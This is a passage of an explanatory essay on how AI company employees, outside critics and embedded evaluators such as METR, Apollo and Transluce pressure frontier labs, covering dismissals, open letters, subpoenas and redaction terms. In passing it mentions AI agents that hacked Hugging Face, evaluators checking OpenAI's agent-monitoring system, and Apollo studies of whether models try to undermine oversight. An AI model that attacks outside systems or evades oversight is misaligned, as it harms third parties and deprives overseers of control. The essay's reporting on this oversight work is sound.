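Most of the people who talk to outside safety groups probably care about safety, so the second example fits Korbak and Balesni better. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. The example also shows that if a company strictly enforces its rules on outside contact, most of the people it punishes will be critics, even if no manager intends that. Wang's case fits less well, because she says she was given a reason that had nothing to do with outsiders.

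As in other retaliation disputes, better evidence would be how the company treated other employees, such as any who discussed work on Signal with disappearing messages. OpenAI hasn't published that information. Balesni himself isn't certain of the motive. He wrote on 8 October that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, but later wrote that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

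Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, put some of these questions to Altman in a letter dated 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also wanted OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It may have more reason to answer in January, when Democrats take control of the House and the committees that can demand documents.

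The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they did the work OpenAI had assigned them and disclosed nothing they shouldn't have. If that is right, they were dissenters who talked to outsiders as part of their jobs. Defending them as whistleblowers means assuming they made the kind of disclosure they deny.

Casar's letter also described a warning by two OpenAI employees that never led to a public resignation. Months before the Hugging Face hack, they told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a New York Times report that the lawmakers cited. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. The employees had named a specific weakness, and the hack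 gave outsiders a way to judge their concern, but the public learned of the warnings only after the hack.

### Signs that others have gone quiet

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. The three made the same claim in their letter, and Wang said she worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, argued that embedded evaluators can't work unless safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators.

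This evidence is second-hand and comes from people who are critical of the company or in a dispute with it. Frightened employees are also more likely than contented ones to contact a dismissed friend. thezvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dismissals. Some staff may have been afraid, but others may have believed the company or thought they didn't know enough to comment.

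The evidence is better on what staff could say before October. Korbak had written publicly, while employed, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. In their letter, the three praised their past freedom to disagree. OpenAI says this freedom continues and "often spirited and highly critical" debates happen every day. Both sides therefore agree that the company tolerated a good deal of open criticism until October.

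Vague reasons for dismissal may frighten people more than a strict rule would, especially if their work includes talking to outsiders. Suppose a researcher has 100 conversations with evaluators in a year and thinks each carries a 0.1% chance of costing her her job. Her chance of dismissal that year is then about 10%. If she would forfeit $4 million in unvested shares, her expected loss is about $380,000. If clear rules cut the risk of each conversation to 0.01%, the expected loss would fall to about $40,000.

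She can also reduce the risk by saying less. She might answer the evaluator's question without telling him that he should have asked a different one, and he wouldn't know what he had missed. So even if OpenAI's staff still talk to evaluators as often as before, the dismissals may have made them less candid.

A survey could detect this better than a count of meetings could. AIWI designed its survey of AI company staff before the dismissals, so it could repeat the questions and compare the answers. Evaluators could also report how many employees declined to speak to them, or asked for a lawyer or manager to be present. Nobody seems to have published either kind of figure for OpenAI.

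The researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not ended that relationship. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. But all three researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Balesni recalled asking colleagues in his last week why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements to access that Altman had already promised, and said "Nobody had a good answer". If his account is right, OpenAI was already limiting access before it dismissed him.

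### How the cases compare

A dash in the table marks a resignation whose circumstances the company does not appear to have disputed.

| Person and role | Concern | Route, and what became public | At stake | Company's account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, AI ethics, Google (2020) | Risks of large language models | A research paper, later published | Her job | She resigned | Left; says Google fired her |
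| Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher, OpenAI (2024) | Security | The board; he later described the shared document | His job | He leaked information | Dismissed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance and forecasting, OpenAI (2024) | Readiness for advanced AI | Refused to sign on leaving; exit terms became public | Nearly $2 million in vested units | It never cancelled vested units | Resigned; OpenAI withdrew most of the terms |
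| Safety executive, OpenAI (2026) | Erotica in ChatGPT | Objected internally; press reported the dispute | Job and reputation | She discriminated against a colleague | Dismissed; denies the charge |
| Zoë Hitzig, researcher, OpenAI (2026) | Advertising | Newspaper essay, no known secrets | Her job | – | Resigned |
| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards lead, Anthropic (2026) | Several dangers to the world | Public letter, no known secrets | His job | – | Resigned |
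| Jacob Coxon, researcher, Anthropic (2026) | Human extinction | Public warning about what researchers believe | Unvested equity | – | Resigned; later testified |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, safety researchers, OpenAI (2026) | Monitoring of models and pace of development | Internal debate and authorised work with evaluators; they deny leaking | Jobs, and a reputation for keeping secrets | They mishandled sensitive information | Dismissed; dispute unresolved |

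People who resigned with a general warning got into less trouble than people who argued inside the company or worked with outsiders. Someone who has resigned can't be fired, and a letter based on opinion reveals no secrets for the employer to sue over, but it also gives readers little to check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a 2024 column, complained that arguments about AI safety had begun to feel "a bit tedious" when the visible harms of language models were more funny than frightening. Coxon's warning may have spread so widely partly because agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, which gave readers an event to compare it with.

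Kokotajlo partly avoided this trade-off. He helped reveal specific information about a contract, which reporters could confirm from documents without exposing technical secrets. Few employees who worry about AI will have such a document. Those who want to warn about an unreleased model usually have to choose between making a claim nobody can check and revealing a fact they have promised to keep secret.

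Third-party evaluators could offer a way out of this choice, because they can examine the fact without publishing it. But the October dismissals suggest that this route is also risky. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch and two co-authors (2026), sets out the sequence. Altman called close access for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, and OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising outside audits on 29 September. Two days later the company dismissed Korbak, its contact for one of those evaluators. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral. OpenAI also says the misconduct went beyond contact with evaluators, and if that is true, the contrast between its public commitments and the dismissal is less damning.

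Even so, an employee in Korbak's position could be dismissed for mishandling information if he told METR too much, but if he told it too little, he would be failing at the job OpenAI had given him and might leave a danger undiscovered. Anthropic has tried to set the limits in advance by telling staff to share information with METR except in named categories, such as the designs of its models. A list like that won't settle every case, but it lets employees check whether a topic is allowed before they discuss it.

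Seven of the ten people in the table worked at OpenAI. This may mean that OpenAI treats critics worse than its rivals do, but the press also watches it unusually closely. Suppose newspapers report half of such disputes at OpenAI and a tenth of those at Anthropic. Then 14 disputes at OpenAI would produce seven known cases and 20 at Anthropic would produce two, so OpenAI would look much worse despite having fewer disputes. People at either company whom reporters don't know are probably missing from the public record, as are those who raised a concern and persuaded their manager.

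## Collective action by employees

A company can dismiss one critical researcher with little disruption, but it can't easily dismiss several hundred. Employees who object together therefore face different incentives from those who resign or speak out alone.

The risk to each employee falls as the group grows. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss five people over an open letter, however many sign, and each signatory would lose $2 million in unvested shares if dismissed. With ten signatories, each has a 50% chance of dismissal and an expected loss of $1 million. With 500, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is $20,000. This assumes the company chooses at random, but it may single out the organisers, who take the largest risk while the list is short.

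Employees also learn from a letter how many colleagues agree with them. In threshold models, people who would never have gone first join once enough others have. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with several AI companies, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a letter saying the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid the others would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

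Employees acting together have more leverage when their skills are scarce. A company that employs 100 specialists of one kind and can hire 20 a year can replace one within three weeks, but would need three years to replace 60. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers get very high pay and favourable vesting schedules, and that companies let them criticise rivals and comment on the AI race online. These researchers have a lot to lose, but many can also afford to leave. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI testified in May 2026 that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and in July he signed an open letter about slowing AI development.

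| Campaign | Demand | Who signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Drop a Pentagon project that used AI on drone footage | Thousands of staff | Google did not renew the contract and promised to avoid weapons work; it dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Altman's return, OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate the chief executive | At least 725 of about 770 staff | The board gave way |
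| *Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Freedom to criticise companies and report risks | 13 current and former staff, six anonymous | Some changes at companies, mostly before the letter; later legislation |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI staff, some anonymous | Both companies signed classified contracts |
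| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | More than 600 staff, including over 20 directors and vice presidents | Google signed a contract the same day |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for international work on ways to slow AI development | 1,134 staff on the first day, 267 of them anonymous | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

### Military contracts

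The campaign against Project Maven is still the model for staff protests against military work. Employees made Google give up the contract, but they couldn't stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier. Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Palantir now sells the system and that the US military has used it, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, to select targets in the Iran conflict.

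Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to a new round of letters in 2026. The company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Staff at Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. The organisers of one letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, verified signatures but let people withhold their names, and the list grew from about 200 to nearly 900 within two weeks.

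OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nolan writes that OpenAI seemed to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected, although OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. They directed the brief at the government and didn't ask Google or OpenAI to give up a contract, which may have made it easier for a senior executive to sign.

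In April, Google staff went much further and asked the company to refuse all classified work, because nobody at Google could check how the military used its models on a secret network. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that Google had proposed contract language against surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the staff considered it unenforceable. The contract Google signed says its AI "is not intended for" those uses, but gives the company no right to veto lawful government decisions. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told The Information that such wording has no legal force. Google called the contract an extension of an existing agreement and said it still opposed both uses without proper human oversight.

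Since 2018, Google had rebuilt its military business and withdrawn its promise not to develop AI for weapons, as The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* describes. The protest was also smaller than in 2018. The 600 signatories were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Many worked at Google DeepMind, which gave their names more weight, but they had not threatened to leave together.

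DeepMind staff in Britain then turned to trade unions. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition, according to Fortune (2026). Only union members took part, and Google pointed out that its UK workforce had held no vote to unionise. Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday" but offered to meet them through Acas, a public mediation body (Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). Recognition covering those subjects might protect organisers better, but wouldn't necessarily give staff a say over military customers.

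### Letters about the dangers of AI

The *Right to Warn* signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks. Many of the changes people associate with the letter came before it. OpenAI had already opened its hotline and abandoned its exit terms, and AIWI reports that Anthropic said it began removing non-disparagement terms on 1 June, three days before the letter appeared. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms, and the reporting on it, explain those changes better than the letter does. The letter may have had more influence on legislators, and AIWI connects the wider case to California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill.

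*Pacing the Frontier* drew almost 90 times as many signatures. Its signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow, or "pace", that work. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many of the signatories he spoke to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

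The letter's modest request probably attracted more signatories. In a hypothetical company of 100 researchers, 60 might support preparing for a slowdown, 20 might want one now, and five might want their employer to stop alone. A letter asking the company to stop alone would get five signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praised the letter for asking about as much as it could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or human extinction. The first day's list of signatories, preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes both Jacob Coxon, who feared extinction, and Sofia Liguori, who was more concerned about military uses.

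### When the employer agrees

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies then endorsed it. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If so, OpenAI had some influence over what its staff appeared to demand.

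The joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* is closer to lobbying by an industry and its workforce than to a protest by the workforce against the industry. The company helped write the text, so it is hard to find much dissent in it. The request also suited the companies. Each says that competition prevents it from slowing down alone, so a system that restrained everyone would put it at less of a disadvantage than acting first.

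Some signatories dissented in the comments they added. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. He was criticising what his employer was doing at the time, whereas OpenAI said in its own statement only that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future".

The employer's endorsement makes signatures harder to interpret, because people may have signed to follow their chief executive rather than because they agreed. However, there is little sign that managers put heavy pressure on staff. A count quoted by thezvi, which used LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. If Anthropic's staff had felt obliged to follow Amodei, more of them would presumably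 have signed. Almost a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some of them feared someone other than their own managers, or didn't trust the endorsement to last.

Later dissenters can still quote an endorsed letter when a company appears to act against it, but the letter doesn't protect them. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had signed such a letter in July.

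### The revolt that brought Altman back

The most successful staff campaign at a frontier AI company supported its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed a letter in which they attacked the board's competence and threatened to leave, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The threat was believable because Microsoft offered to hire them and the head of Salesforce offered to match their pay. Fortune (2023) concluded that OpenAI could not withstand losing so many people. Altman returned within the week.

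Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. His dismissal coincided with a tender offer, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, and OpenAI had recently been valued at $86 billion. If an employee had $2 million of units to sell and thought Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale from 30% to 90%, his return would be worth an expected $1.2 million to her. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises reporting that many staff didn't want to work for Microsoft, partly because of its bureaucracy and partly because they expected to lose money.

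Many signatories also seem to have been loyal to Altman. Some held visas that depended on their jobs, and *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) treats their willingness to sign as evidence of loyalty. This evidence is weaker if they thought the threat to resign was a bluff or expected Microsoft to sponsor their visas.

People who later gave evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described other motives. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety there, said she signed because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety, according to a court report carried by SarkariForms. Ilya Sutskever had helped remove Altman and accused him in a memo of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune (2026)). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had complained that Altman told different people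 different things, but she also supported his return because she thought the company was in danger (Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). These accounts were given more than two years later, but they show that signing didn't always mean confidence in Altman.

Peer pressure is harder to document. Once 725 people had signed, only about 45 employees had not, and a returning chief executive could easily have learned their names. An employee who sided with the board would have gained almost nothing by refusing, since one missing signature couldn't save the board. These conditions favour what Kuran called preference falsification, but they don't show how many people signed against their own judgement.

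Employees had help in winning this dispute. Investors led by Thrive Capital were also trying to bring Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and Microsoft's job offer gave staff another place to work. Campaigners against the Pentagon contracts had no allies with comparable money. The revolt also shows that employees who are hard to replace can use their leverage against the people meant to restrain a company. OpenAI's board existed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and the staff helped to remove most of the directors who had tried to use the board's power.

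### Protesters whom companies dismissed

Google and Microsoft have treated some protesters much more harshly than the signatories of these letters. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organisers said some had not. In 2025 Microsoft dismissed employees who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event to protest against its work for Israel's military, and others after a sit-in at its president's office. It said they had broken company rules.

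After Google signed its Pentagon contract, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote under his own name that he was "incredibly ashamed" to work there, and gave an interview to the press (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). The *Pacing the Frontier* list still gave Google as his employer three months later.

Status probably affects how much criticism Google tolerates, because a company that dismisses a cloud engineer can hire from a much larger pool than one that dismisses a famous researcher. Scarce skills don't always protect employees from dismissal, though, as OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 show. The Google cases also differed in subject and conduct. Kirsch posted on social media, while the dismissed workers occupied offices, which many employers would punish regardless of the cause. Separating status from conduct would require knowing what happens to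 a famous researcher who joins a sit-in, or to an ordinary cloud engineer who publicly calls the company shameful.

### Whether researchers now shape policy

Curi makes the strongest claim for employees' power in an October 2026 article for Axios, describing a small group of researchers who challenge executives, influence policy and complicate negotiations with Washington. OpenAI's staff claim some credit for changes at the company, including its recent support for an Illinois transparency bill and its last-minute support for a Californian bill on independent audits. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called it an incredible partner.

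These people have different interests, so their agreement is some evidence that staff pressure changed OpenAI's position. But employees may overestimate their own influence, and an official who dislikes the new position may prefer to blame OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also has a reason to deny that its staff pushed it, since responding to its own technology sounds more principled than giving in to pressure.

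Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, decided not to give a further $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes some AI regulation. He and his wife had given it $25 million in 2025 (Gizmodo) and had committed $50 million in all, according to the Brennan Center, so the cancelled donation was apparently the other half. Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised the network. Seven current employees had also given more than $215,000 to a rival group that favours stricter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Curi mentions the researchers' criticism alongside the cancellation but gives no explanation from Brockman, so that account doesn't establish whether the criticism influenced him.

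Customers had objected too. The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT say that 700,000 people have pledged to cancel ChatGPT over the Brockmans' political gifts, which included another $25 million to a group supporting Donald Trump (Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026)). If one in ten of them cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose about $17 million a year. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, so a 0.1% fall in the company's value would cost him $30 million, more than the donation. Angry customers or departing researchers could each plausibly cause a fall that large, and no public evidence shows which worried him more.

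Events outside the company also gave it reasons to support the two bills. In September, after the Hugging Face hack, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called such behaviour by AI agents a "warning shot". Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to political backlash and safety incidents. Executives now expect some regulation, so they try to shape it instead of opposing all of it. A company with no critical employees might have supported the same bills for that reason.

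All these pressures grew within a few months, so their timing can't show which of them changed OpenAI's position. Cases where they conflicted are more informative. Many employees disagreed with a powerful customer over the Pentagon contracts, and at both Google and OpenAI the customer got its way. Employees may have real influence over state bills, but it is probably greatest when other pressures already favour what they want. They may affect when a company changes its position, or which of several acceptable bills it supports, more than whether it changes at all.

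Employees' influence also depends on knowing what the company is doing. Anthropic privately promoted a draft federal bill that would have overridden much of the state legislation on frontier AI and made it hard for the government to halt a model's training. Wiblin argues that this secrecy made it very difficult for staff to object. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

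### What could weaken this leverage

Researchers have leverage because several rich companies want to hire them. They would get fewer offers if AI investment fell or two frontier companies merged. A coordinated slowdown, which many of them want, might also reduce offers if companies responded by hiring fewer people to build new models. Training more researchers would have a similar effect over several years. Companies can also change the balance of opinion among their staff without dismissing anyone, by hiring people who are less likely to object.

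Automation may matter more. Axios reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude now writes over 80% of the company's code. If people do all the work at a company and 60% of its researchers walk out, output falls by 60%. If AI systems can do half the work unaided, the same walkout cuts output by only 30%, and managers have less reason to give in. For a while, though, automation could give employees more leverage. A company that needs only 50 people to supervise its AI researchers would be very vulnerable if 30 of those people left, and 50 people can organise more easily than 5,000. That advantage would last only until the AI systems needed less supervision.

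Employees who expect to become easier to replace have reason to seek commitments now that don't depend on their staying hard to replace. Google's promise after Project Maven lasted less than seven years, and the staff who won it could not enforce it. A commitment written into a contract with an outside evaluator or into state law would be harder for a company to drop.

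## Critics and campaigners outside the companies

Outside critics can't pressure an AI company by withdrawing their labour, but the company can't fire them either. They may have to stop if they lose something they need for their work, and some need the cooperation of the company they criticise.

| Critic | Depends mainly on | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | A university salary, research grants, sometimes special access to models | The university or funder; the company, if the research needs its models |
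| Journalist | An employer or subscribers, and sources | Editors, readers and frightened sources |
| Advocacy group | Donations, and legislators who will listen | Donors and legislators |
| Street protester | Members' time and their willingness to risk arrest | The members themselves |
| Former employee | Savings, often in the old company's shares, and a reputation in the industry | The market; the old employer, if it controls when the shares can be sold |
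| Third-party evaluator | Permission to examine models and records, and donations or fees | The company under examination, and donors |

A tenured professor is probably the hardest of these critics to pressure, because the university pays the same salary whatever an AI company thinks of the research. Evaluators are the most exposed to pressure from the company. Some people belong to two of these groups, as Ryan Greenblatt did when he was both a METR contractor and a campaigner.

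### Subpoenas and legal threats

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from its non-profit origins. In 2025, during that litigation, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home during dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill.

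Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that took Musk's side. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon's question was fair, since a company in a lawsuit has good reason to ask whether a competitor is paying its critics. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill for the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that he might be risking his career by doing so. He still worked there in July 2026.

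Answering a subpoena takes a far larger share of a small group's budget than of a large company's. If the legal work costs $40,000, a group with an annual budget of $400,000 loses more than a month's spending. A demand for the group's messages may do more damage than the bill, because an AI company employee who has written privately to a campaigner then has to consider that the employer's lawyers could read the exchange.

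A company sent the AI Whistleblowing Initiative a cease-and-desist letter after the group contacted it and asked its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Karl Koch, the initiative's founder, told Transformer that the group had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. He was comfortable with the group's legal position but regretted the time spent on "roadblocks". Koch wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. The company's reasons are therefore unknown, and it has never had to defend the letter in public.

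### Money in elections

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, the political network that some OpenAI researchers later criticised. It began with more than $100 million in commitments. Its organisers want one national set of rules, and argue that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. Their first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

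This kind of spending can influence politicians who are never attacked. A network with $100 million could spend $2 million in each of 50 races, more than many state legislators raise in a career, but it doesn't have to. If it spends heavily against two sponsors of AI bills, everyone else thinking of sponsoring one can see that they might be targeted too.

The attacks can also backfire. Transformer observes that voters are overwhelmingly sceptical of AI and favour regulating it, so a candidate may gain from having AI investors as opponents. Industry money also supports some candidates who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs them. Legislators who want to regulate AI can therefore find wealthy allies, though these include a company that the legislation would cover.

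Protesters who break the law take a greater personal risk. Members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on building AI more capable than people, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and faced criminal charges. The case also brought them publicity in November 2025, when an investigator from the public defender's office, which represented them, walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman to serve him with a subpoena to testify. A campaign that relies on arrests can get news coverage from a prosecution, but it can recruit only people who can risk a criminal record, which excludes most foreign researchers on work visas.

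### What evaluators agree to

Evaluators give up some freedom to speak in exchange for access to evidence that no other outsider sees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a difficult negotiation in October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

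Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use its internal systems much as its own risk assessment teams do. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' internal design. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but says it will generally try to share details of it when an assessment needs them. The six have signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

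Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

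OpenAI began with a much smaller experiment, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's devices, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what kind of redactions OpenAI had made. They said they expected more transparency in future.

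In November OpenAI agreed to further assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and at least two of the evaluators can now discuss the effect of redactions.

| Arrangement | Staff and length | What the evaluator may publish | What it may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Its findings, without approval | That they exist, and whether it disagrees |
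| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One person each, three weeks | A broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Two reports on whether models try to undermine oversight | How they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A report on OpenAI's alignment tests, with no results for internal-only models | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

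Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is just unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning can therefore show Apollo where to look, but OpenAI can keep the warning itself out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

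Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on requests for extra access, and prevents them from publishing results on models it uses only internally, which may be its most capable. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to that committee. The directors will therefore learn things the public won't, but this helps only if they are willing to act on them.

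A company also influences the result by choosing what an assessment covers. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI, but the first assessment covers a single large training run. thezvi points out that none of the four November assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

### When the evidence is redacted

METR's first reports under the new terms at Anthropic appeared on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined what Anthropic had written in August about the risk that its models would automate AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic didn't prevent METR from publishing this disagreement.

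The second report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

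Both sides may have behaved reasonably. If the evidence shows how to make AI research faster, publishing it could speed up the race that many evaluators want to slow down. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't interpret the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement on the points where judgement matters most.

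Greater access may make this problem worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier exercise that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. By November METR could see far more at Anthropic but could show readers a smaller share of the information that mattered to its conclusions. Those conclusions were probably better informed but harder for others to check.

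The right to disclose redactions makes a large difference to what readers can infer. Suppose an evaluator finds six reassuring pieces of evidence and four worrying ones, and the company removes three of the worrying ones as trade secrets. Readers would see six reassuring pieces and one worrying one. If the evaluator can say that three important pieces are missing, readers know that the true balance might be six to four. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, they might not have known that anything was missing.

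### Who pays, and who can end it

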